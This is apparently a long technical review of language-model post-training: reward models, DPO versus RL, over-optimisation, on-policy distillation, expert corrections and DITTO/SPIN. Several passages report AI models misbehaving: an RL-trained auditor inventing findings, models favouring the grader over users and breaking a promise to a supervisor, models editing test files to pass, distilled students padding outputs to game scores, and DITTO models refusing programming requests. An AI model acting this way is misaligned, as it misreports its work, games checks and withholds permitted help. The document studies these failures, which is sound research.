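In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, the RL models had information that the supervised models lacked, because their reward model had learned from people's choices between summaries. Swamy and colleagues asked what RL adds when both methods learn from the same data. In practice, training a reward model and then running RL against it usually produces a better model than training the policy directly on the data, even though direct training should work at least as well. A reward model fitted to a dataset cannot contain more information about what people want than the dataset does, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements.

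The puzzle arises only for learned rewards, because a verifier that runs a program or looks up the right answer adds a new fact with every check. The model can therefore learn things that the original data did not contain.

### From preferences to a reward

To collect preference data, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then usually fit a reward model r with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

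probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities.

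The formula assumes that the choices reflect a single scale of quality. When developers pool the choices of many raters, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It scores a response by the policy's own log-probability for it, relative to a reference model's. Ignoring the reference model, a policy that gives response A a probability of 0.02 and response B a probability of 0.01 predicts that people will prefer A two times in three. If they do prefer A, training increases the ratio of A's probability to B's. DPO is "offline" because it uses only stored responses, while RL is "online" because the policy keeps generating new ones.

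### When the two routes must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that under three assumptions both routes lead to exactly the same policy, however few comparisons there are and however little they cover:

- The available reward functions are exactly those that some available policy's log-probabilities can express.
- Both routes find the exact optimum.
- RL maximises the average reward plus a bonus for varied output, with no reference model.

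The proof uses the fact that the best policy under that RL objective gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward). If the fitted reward is the logarithm of some policy's probabilities, exp(reward) equals those probabilities. In the example, RL would turn the scores log 0.02 and log 0.01 back into 0.02 and 0.01. A second version of the theorem covers DPO and RL with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, provided the model can represent the best policy.

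The first assumption looks realistic, since developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network. But a network that can represent two functions may still need far more examples to learn one than the other. The theorem does not account for this difference because it compares only the optima.

### Testing the explanations on summaries

To find out where theory and practice differ, Swamy and colleagues returned to the Reddit summarisation task and its human preferences, using models from Pythia, an open research family. They used DPO for both offline and online training, so that only the training pairs differed. Offline training used the pairs in the dataset. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new pair. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint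 as the policy and was trained on the same human comparisons.

Online training clearly won when both methods had the same number of updates and GPT-4o was the judge. It also improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO, and by more than a second pass over the human comparisons did.

The gap remained even though both versions used the same penalty for straying from the reference model. Some researchers attribute the gap to offline methods straying too far, which may still contribute. The results also barely changed when the team nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the SFT dataset and having the reward model rank the policy's summaries of them. This seems to count against another suggestion, that redundant samples make the optimisation easier even when they don't change its solution.

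Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many models, with comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved the offline DPO model, but it only matched offline DPO when it started from the SFT model. Ranking more samples from the SFT model, which had written the original data, added little, whereas ranking samples from an improved model helped.

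This complicates their theoretical argument against the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. They argue that the reward model supplies the labels, so the samples add no new human judgement, and that with unlimited computation one could find the best policy for a given reward without sampling. On-policy samples are therefore unnecessary in principle, but searching with them may still take the least computation.

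Another proposal is that reward models handle unfamiliar outputs better than policies do. When the team needed to choose the best of several new summaries, a separate reward model did choose better than a policy's log-probabilities. But the reward model was also more accurate on familiar held-out comparisons, so its advantage was not limited to unfamiliar outputs. This left the question of why the same network, given the same data, learns to judge summaries better than to write them.

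### Checking can be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues answer that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward first therefore tends to produce a simple rule for judging summaries, and RL then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas direct training searches all policies. Restricting direct training to the same smaller set would in theory give the same result, but the only known practical way to do that is to learn the reward first.

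A wedding seating plan, for example, is easier to check than to make. Checking one means looking for two guests at the same table who have quarrelled, while making one means seating everyone so that no table has such a pair. A newcomer who studied a few good and bad plans could infer the rule about quarrels and then try arrangements until one satisfied it. Copying the good plans would help little with next month's guest list. The paper's own example is a maze, where a few successful routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must specify which way to turn at every junction.

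For some questions, checking an answer is as hard as finding it. Someone who can tell whether Edith Marlow founded the Harwell Brass Band already knows who founded it. A reward learned from other questions can't help much with such questions, because it contains no shorter rule for picking out the right name.

Two experiments tested the explanation by removing the gap. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them took almost no planning. Online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Computing this score requires the reference summary, and anything that has the reference summary can copy it. Here online training gave no improvement, though another pass of offline DPO gave a small one.

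Both results fit the explanation, but each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries leave little room for one method to do better than another. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, because nobody could predict the exact wording of the reference for a new post. The evidence from model size is more direct. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

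If the explanation is right, the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to learn the writing task directly. On ordinary summaries, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the team varied the amount of data, so even the full dataset was probably far too small for this task.

These experiments used human preferences, which makes them more relevant to alignment than most work on mathematics. But their offline method was DPO rather than SFT on demonstrations, so they compare two ways of using the same judgements and don't test judgements against demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues expect the argument to extend to rewards inferred from demonstrations. It will be stronger for some behaviours than others. Spotting an insult is easier than writing a tactful reply, but judging whether a long medical answer is honest about the evidence may require the same reading as writing a good one.

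### When good answers are rare

A reward can only reinforce answers that the model already writes. Suppose a model refuses one kind of harmful request 1% of the time, and RL samples eight responses to each prompt. The model will refuse at least once on only 7.7% of the prompts. If the reward depends only on whether the model refused, all eight responses to each of the other prompts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from those prompts. If a few demonstrations first raise the refusal rate to 20%, the model will refuse at least once on 83% of the prompts.

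A learned reward model seldom gives two responses exactly the same score, so it provides a signal even when all eight are bad. But if all eight comply with a request that should be refused, the signal only favours the least bad compliance, perhaps the response with the longest warning at the top. The model being trained can't learn to refuse from this signal unless it produces a refusal at some point. The generation–verification gap is therefore most useful when good answers are hard to write reliably but common enough to find by sampling.

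### When the reward model is wrong

The reward model learned from particular responses, but RL changes which responses it has to score. An imitator has a similar problem when it acts in situations that the demonstrations never covered, and RL adds to the difficulty by favouring responses that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose 0.1% of responses have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others. The highest-scoring of ten randomly chosen responses has the flaw 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has it 63% of the time.

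Length is a common example. People tend to prefer longer answers, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that reward models can learn this preference. A policy can then raise its score by adding words.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the general effect, called over-optimisation, in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against those. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. Later researchers found the same rise and fall with DPO, which does not use a separate reward model.

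How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data supports the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5σ, and moving further than 3.0 nats from the starting policy cannot raise that maximum. With 100,000 comparisons the maximum gain is 3.9σ, at 7.6 nats, so a hundred times as much data raises it by about 58%.

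The theoretical model does not let a reward model generalise from one response to similar ones, as real reward models can, so Aouad and colleagues also tested the shape of the curve experimentally. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and compared pairs of responses. Smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. They still diminished when about a third of the labels were flipped to imitate inconsistent raters.

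The first few thousand comparisons bring much of the available gain, which helps a developer with little human data. But the experiment used the 70-billion-parameter judge to find each peak, and a developer would need fresh human ratings to know when to stop. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of running RL, and they leave tests with human raters to future work.

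Improving or updating the reward model helps up to a point. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier findings that larger reward models lead to higher gold scores and that policy size matters little. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement.

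How the judge scores a model's work also matters. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. Their first rewards scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. This happened even when the researchers had planted the hidden behaviour and so knew what it was. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target was harder to fool. The researchers also had to include targets with no hidden behaviour, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms.

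### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to act on what it believes the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what developers intend, this model behaves just like one that follows their intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

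Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the model's coding style changes with the grader's preference, the model is putting that preference ahead of the users'. The documents need to state both preferences because a helpful model that learned only the grader's might reasonably assume that users shared it. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

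In a first check on models the researchers had trained to please a known party, the method identified that party in most tests, though the model trained to please users often still appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during the run, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

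A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look better. The gap also widened on a task that tempted the model to falsify records.

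Cheating during training strengthened the effect. Redwood Research had used RL to produce models that passed coding tests by editing the test files. In one such version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the grader's preference changed the rate of a coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 trend comes from one RL run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. RL may not always produce reward-seeking, or the method may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could be due to a poor set-up.

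Reward-seeking can spread without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with success. Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts include reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. If training keeps only the successes, 12 of every 52 rollouts kept will include that reasoning, so its share rises from 20% to 23% in one step. A trait that never appears in the samples has zero covariance with success, however useful it would be, which is the same problem as rare success. In the paper's simulation with a simple policy, traits that correlated positively with reward spread and those that correlated negatively declined.

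Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more common, and tests it on several RL pipelines. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesises that training on more diverse RL tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that exploits one kind of coding test doesn't help on the other tasks, but working out what the grader will reward can help on all of them. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

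Lin and colleagues addressed the problem of fixed prompts by varying the rules in their SFT data, so that the model would have to read the prompt. But in RL, the same variety may also strengthen the incentive to learn what the grader rewards, especially where the grader's criteria conflict with the prompt.

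## Learning from a teacher's corrections of the model's own outputs

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own text, as RL does, but with feedback on every token, as in SFT. A second model, the teacher, provides the feedback.

### How on-policy distillation works

One round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that response and gives its own probability for each token, given the text before it. The teacher writes nothing, so this takes a single pass.
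3. Software subtracts the student's log-probability for each token from the teacher's.
4. The difference becomes that token's advantage in the policy-gradient loss, so training favours tokens that the teacher finds likelier than the student does.

Write s for the text so far, π for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence:

loss at s = average of [log π(a | s) − log q(a | s)] over tokens a sampled from the student

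Suppose the student has written "The color of the sky is":

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.41 |
| green | 0.3 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| grey | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

The scores average −0.79 when weighted by the student's probabilities, so the reverse KL is 0.79. If the student writes "green" and then stops, the stop may score close to zero, because ending the sentence there is reasonable even after a wrong colour. Thinking Machines Lab's report *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows this in a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the puzzle as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that began the mistaken approach, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

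The usual loss ignores a token's effect on later scores, so it doesn't penalise a harmless-looking token for leading to low scores later. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that including later scores would give the correct gradient for the whole response, but the worst-case bound on the gradient's variance would then grow with the fourth power of the response's length instead of its square. Thinking Machines Lab tried giving later scores some weight and saw no improvement.

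The score also shows that "green" was a poor choice, but not that "blue" was a good one. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) states that a negative score raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. A good token that the student almost never writes therefore gets little help. If a model nearly always complies with some harmful request, penalising one compliant opening may mostly promote other compliant openings. Comparing the teacher's and student's full distributions avoids this problem but requires the teacher's probabilities for many tokens at each position.

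### From Generalised Knowledge Distillation to the Thinking Machines report

Older forms of distillation train the student on fixed text written by the teacher or by people. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced Generalised Knowledge Distillation, which treats the teacher as the expert in a DAgger-like procedure. Two independent settings control how much of the training text the student writes and which divergence the loss uses, including the direction of the KL.

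The teacher was a T5 model with about three billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. The students had already been through SFT, so their text was good enough for the teacher to correct. Averaged over student sizes, training on the student's own text produced 2.1 times as much improvement as the usual distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in school mathematics. The smallest student improved more when trained on only its own summaries of 5% of the news articles than when trained by standard distillation on all the articles with their human-written summaries.

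Training on the student's own text generally helped, whichever divergence the team used. The best divergence varied by task, and for summaries the choice hardly mattered when the student always wrote its most probable token. The source of the text therefore seems to have mattered more than the direction of the KL. But every student was much smaller than its teacher, so misspecification may explain much of the benefit. Gains were smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Agarwal and colleagues report that distillation on a broad set of instructions improved scores by two percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, and by one on MMLU.

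Thinking Machines Lab applied the method to reasoning. SFT on 400,000 model-written examples brought an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to 60% on the 2024 AIME problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%, using about 77,000 prompts with four responses each. The lab estimated, by extrapolating from its SFT results, that SFT would need about two million examples to reach 70%.

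On that estimate, distillation used a ninth as much computation as further SFT if the SFT responses already existed, and a thirtieth as much if a teacher had to write them. Both figures exclude the first 400,000 examples, which the two routes share. With those included, the SFT route used about 3.4 times as much computation as the distillation route in the first case and 4.4 times as much in the second.

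The comparison with RL comes from the Qwen3 team's own report. Both methods started from a score of 55.0% on the same problems. RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. Neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher.

### One score per response or one per token

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the saving over RL to the density of the feedback:

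| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback on 1,000 tokens | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrator | 1,000 target tokens | Written responses |
| RL with a final score | Model | One score | A verifier or reward model |
| On-policy distillation | Model | 1,000 scores | A teacher's token probabilities |

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the response. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. Scoring each token in a thousand-token response can provide far more information, although many of the scores are close to zero.

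To compare RL with distillation directly, the lab trained the Qwen3 base model on mathematics with RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, so the lab estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. But the teacher had to learn a good strategy through RL before the copy could learn it through distillation.

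The lab then repeated the distillation with a single calculus problem. After 20 updates, each using 256 new attempts at that problem, the student roughly matched its teacher on the AIME problems. The 5,120 attempts gave the teacher many different situations to score, whereas SFT on one written solution would have given the student a single text to memorise. The result is encouraging for developers with few prompts, although this teacher was unusually similar to its student.

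More varied prompts still help. With the same amount of computation, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, got better results from one attempt at each of many problems than from several attempts at fewer problems. They also found that the distilled model's advantage over the model before distillation largely disappeared when each had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. This suggests that on-policy distillation, like RL, mainly makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

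### Restoring behaviour lost in fine-tuning

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained the finished Qwen3-8B assistant on the company's internal documents, which taught it new facts but damaged its ability to follow instructions. In one run, 30% of the training data were ordinary chat prompts with answers from the original Qwen3-8B. The lab then ran on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original model as teacher and no company documents:

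| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval, and the score on company questions also rose. No proportion of chat data mixed in during SFT fully preserved the IFEval score.

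The lab also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own stored answers, and its IFEval score fell. Self-SFT caused similar forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps generating new text while the teacher stays fixed, so the teacher's scores correct the student when it drifts. The lab reports that fine-tuning on stored answers does harm at any practical learning rate, but Joshi and colleagues' later results with gentler SFT are a reason to test that claim more widely.

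Of these experiments, this one is the closest to preserving alignment training, because the restored behaviour was unrelated to the new documents. But it covers only instruction following, and the method requires prompts that bring out the lost behaviour. Ordinary chat prompts might not reveal that a model had stopped refusing a rare kind of request.

### Experts who finish what the student starts

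Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far student agents that repair software drift from the situations their expert meets. The students had been trained with SFT to imitate this expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran the students and the expert 50 times on each of 10 tasks, then used a separate model to turn each interaction history into a list of numbers, so that they could measure the distance between the two sets. The distance rose sharply after about turn 10 and was still rising after turn 30.

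DAgger would query the expert for an action at every turn the student reaches. In a post about the work, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer explains why this is awkward for language models. Each query makes the expert process a new history from the beginning, and a single corrective action doesn't produce a finished repair that software tests can check.

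On-policy expert corrections require only one handover. The student works until a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30, then the expert takes over and finishes. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers keep episodes whose repairs pass the tests and compute the SFT loss only on the expert's turns, with the student's turns kept as context.

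The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The 32-billion-parameter student started at 31.2%. Further SFT on 3,000 full expert demonstrations raised its score to 36.0%, while a mixture of 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrections raised it to 40.0%. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points. A published model trained on full demonstrations had a reported score of 40.2%, but it scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

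Training benefited from the situations the student reached, but not from imitating its actions in them. When the researchers included the student's turns in the loss, the score fell to 31.8%, almost its starting level. SFT on episodes that the student had completed successfully by itself made the model much worse. Some of those episodes passed the tests despite poor steps, such as reading files over and over, and SFT reinforced those steps too. Even among the expert corrections, removing episodes with repetitive behaviour raised the score by 3.6 points. Training on its own turns did less harm to the smaller, seven-billion-parameter student, but brought little benefit.

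### Mixing student and teacher turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the original algorithm. A random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts at each turn. The teacher supplies the action it would take at every turn, and SFT trains the student on the teacher's actions. The teacher acts on every turn in the first round of data collection, on 80% of turns in the second and on 60% in the last three.

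The students were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, out of the 466 that would run on the team's system:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on teacher's episodes | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
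| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Mixed turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

For the smaller student, on-policy distillation was barely better than SFT. Li and colleagues explain that a weak student's episodes soon go wrong, so the teacher mostly scores situations from which the student is unlikely to recover. Mixing in occasional good turns from the teacher keeps the episode productive. Early in training, with about 3,000 samples, the student solved 20% of a 100-problem subset with mixed turns and 13% with on-policy distillation. Mixed turns, the best method here, never trained on episodes that the student had run alone, because the teacher still took at least 60% of turns at the end of training.

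With the same number of collection rounds, the mixed-turn method solved 18 more problems than on-policy distillation for the smaller student and 17 more for the larger one. The other baselines are harder to compare because their training data differed in size. GRPO used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. SFT had 684 successful episodes, while the mixed-turn method collected 2,560 before discarding those without a valid submission. The study calls SWE-bench Verified out-of-domain, but the benchmark involves the same kind of software repair as the training tasks, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to different work.

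### Where the teacher's scores mislead

The student's text can be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the demonstrator's text is to the student. *O²PD* (2026) tested a Qwen3 teacher that solved 85.8% of MATH500 problems by itself and a student that solved 73.8%. When the teacher continued the student's partial solutions, its accuracy fell as those solutions got longer. Some decline is unavoidable, because a nearly complete solution leaves little to change. But *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that accuracy fell markedly with length when the student's attempt was leading to a wrong answer, which is when correction matters most.

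According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), after the student makes a wrong step, the teacher splits its probability between continuing in line with the error and backtracking, so it may reward the student for continuing. Fu and colleagues show an example of a student stuck in a loop. The teacher also gave the repeated tokens high probability, so its scores didn't penalise the repetition. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a student only on problems it was failing. The student's predictions on its own text moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on new problems fell.

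One remedy is to stop the feedback once the teacher's scores no longer distinguish clearly between the student's likely next tokens. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) does this and reports better results than scoring whole responses. However, this also removes feedback late in the response, in situations that on-policy training was supposed to cover. Before distillation, *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead uses RL to train the teacher to finish the student's partial solutions correctly.

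A more capable teacher can produce a worse student. Wang and colleagues tried four teachers on a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the most capable one produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME problems. This teacher gave lower scores to the student's correct answers than to its incorrect ones. The best results came from an RL-trained teacher of the same size as the student. If the teacher is weaker than the student, full imitation would pull the student down to the teacher's level. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore transfers only the difference between a better and a worse small model.

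Students can exploit a training procedure based on reverse KL, even though Thinking Machines Lab calls the measure "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. Wang and colleagues averaged the token scores over each response, which lets a student dilute a penalty by writing more. If 100 tokens of bad reasoning average −1, adding 900 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.1. Other students learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop. In both cases the scores improved while accuracy collapsed. Limiting extreme token scores prevented this in their experiments.

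Errors also arise when the student and teacher use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the marker that opens the student's reasoning is split by the student's tokeniser into a bracket, a word and another bracket, while the teacher's tokeniser splits it inside the word. The teacher therefore gives the lone bracket a low probability even though the text is right. Ignoring such markers raised a student's average on five mathematics tests from 36.4% to 40.7%, but most of that gain came from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems.

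### Paying for each correction

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Expert corrections need only the teacher's actions, but producing them costs more than scoring existing text. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studied how to spend a limited teacher budget on agents that search Wikipedia, act in a simulated household or work at a command line. Letting the teacher take over for a few turns, without finishing the task, beat the best SFT result on the search and command-line tasks, with estimated teacher costs 20% and 83% lower, respectively.

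On the search task, the benefit of longer teacher continuations levelled off after two or three turns, probably because they lead into situations created by the teacher's own actions. Correcting only the episodes that the student had failed saved 30% compared with correcting all kinds of episode, with similar accuracy. In both cases the teacher continued to the end of the episode, and the researchers kept only its successful attempts.

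A person cannot give a meaningful probability for every token, so on-policy distillation in its usual form is impossible with a human teacher. There would also be too many responses to score. Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics run scored about 308,000, which would take one person about 14 working years at five minutes each. It is more realistic for a person to take over from the student. Lauffer and colleagues suggest extending their method to human experts, but none of these studies tried it.

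Suppose a person takes an hour to write a full demonstration, 10 minutes to read the student's work so far, and another 10 to write three good turns. In 100 hours, they could write 100 demonstrations or 300 three-turn corrections. If they wrote only one turn each time, they could make 450 corrections but would produce half as many corrected turns, because they would spend most of their time reading. Short continuations therefore make sense for human teachers as well as models.

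Choosing which episodes to correct is harder. Software tests can pick out failed repairs, but a person may have to read every answer to find the dishonest ones.

Corrections also go out of date faster than demonstrations, because they address the mistakes of one model at one stage of training, and its successor may make different ones. A good demonstration stays useful for any model that can learn from it. Lauffer and colleagues got their best result with about two full demonstrations for every correction, so a budget for human work would probably need to cover both.

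## Turning fixed human demonstrations into on-policy training

A developer with only a handful of human demonstrations can sample as many attempts from the model as they like, but on-policy training also needs a way to score them. Several methods derive the score from the demonstrations, so they need no stronger model to act as teacher, no verifier and nobody to correct the model's attempts. Most assume that a demonstration is better than whatever the model wrote for the same prompt, so every new attempt provides a comparison that nobody has to label.

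### DITTO

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used this idea to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. A short round of SFT on the demonstrations produces a first policy.
2. The current policy writes several responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Software ranks the demonstrations first, then the current policy's responses, then those of earlier versions, newest to oldest. It draws pairs from this ranking. In each batch, 70% of pairs set a demonstration against a current response, 20% set one against an older response, and 10% set a newer response against an older one.
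4. DPO trains the policy to prefer the higher-ranked text in each pair, and the process returns to step 2.

Pairing seven demonstrations with ten responses each gives 70 new pairs per round. The older responses stay in the data because training against only the current ones lowers the probability of those outputs alone, which can lead to overfitting. Ranking newer responses above older ones assumes that the model improves every round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually did, though it isn't guaranteed to.

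They tested DITTO on 20 writers, half of them authors of emails and blog posts and half of news articles, with seven texts from each for training. The model was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral that could already follow instructions. GPT-4 read a held-out text by the writer and chose which of two outputs sounded more like it. These win rates, in per cent, average each method's comparisons with all its rivals:

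| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, demonstrations in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

SFT's win rate also varied more across the ten writers of emails and blog posts, from 18% to 86%, compared with 58% to 82% for DITTO.

In a second test, 16 people each wrote four demonstration emails, then judged outputs for two new email tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, GPT-4 with the demonstrations 51.6%, and GPT-4 with the participant's own prompt 46.9%. Each win rate is based on 128 judgements, but only 32 of those compared DITTO directly with SFT.

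Much of DITTO's benefit came from fresh sampling. When the researchers generated all the responses at the start instead of generating new ones during training, its win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Leaving out the comparisons between demonstrations and older responses lowered the win rate from 70.1% to 63.6%.

Demonstrations also used a person's time well. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and separately judged 500 pairs of model outputs. DPO on the 500 judgements did not match DITTO on the four demonstrations, even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on those demonstrations, possibly because the pairs rarely included anything close to what the researcher wanted. This is weak evidence because only one person was involved.

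DITTO training damaged other abilities. One writer's model dropped from 31% to 13% on HumanEval, a programming test, and DITTO models often refused to write programs. Shaikh and colleagues had stored the new style in a small set of added weights, so they could restore the score by switching those weights off for programming requests. That fix would not work for a behaviour such as honesty, which should apply to every request.

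Style also suits DITTO's main assumption, because a writer's own text is the best example of their style. On factual or medical questions, the model's answer may sometimes be better than a hurried human one, and DITTO would then train the model against the better answer. Shaikh and colleagues give a condition under which the model would outperform the demonstrator, but they also define the demonstrator's policy as the one with the highest average reward, which no model could exceed.

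### SPIN and its equivalence to SFT

DITTO resembles an earlier method for larger datasets, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the model from the previous round, π_old, responds to every prompt in the SFT dataset. A new model π then learns to prefer the demonstration y to the old model's response y′:

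SPIN loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

m = λ × [log(π(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_old(y′))]

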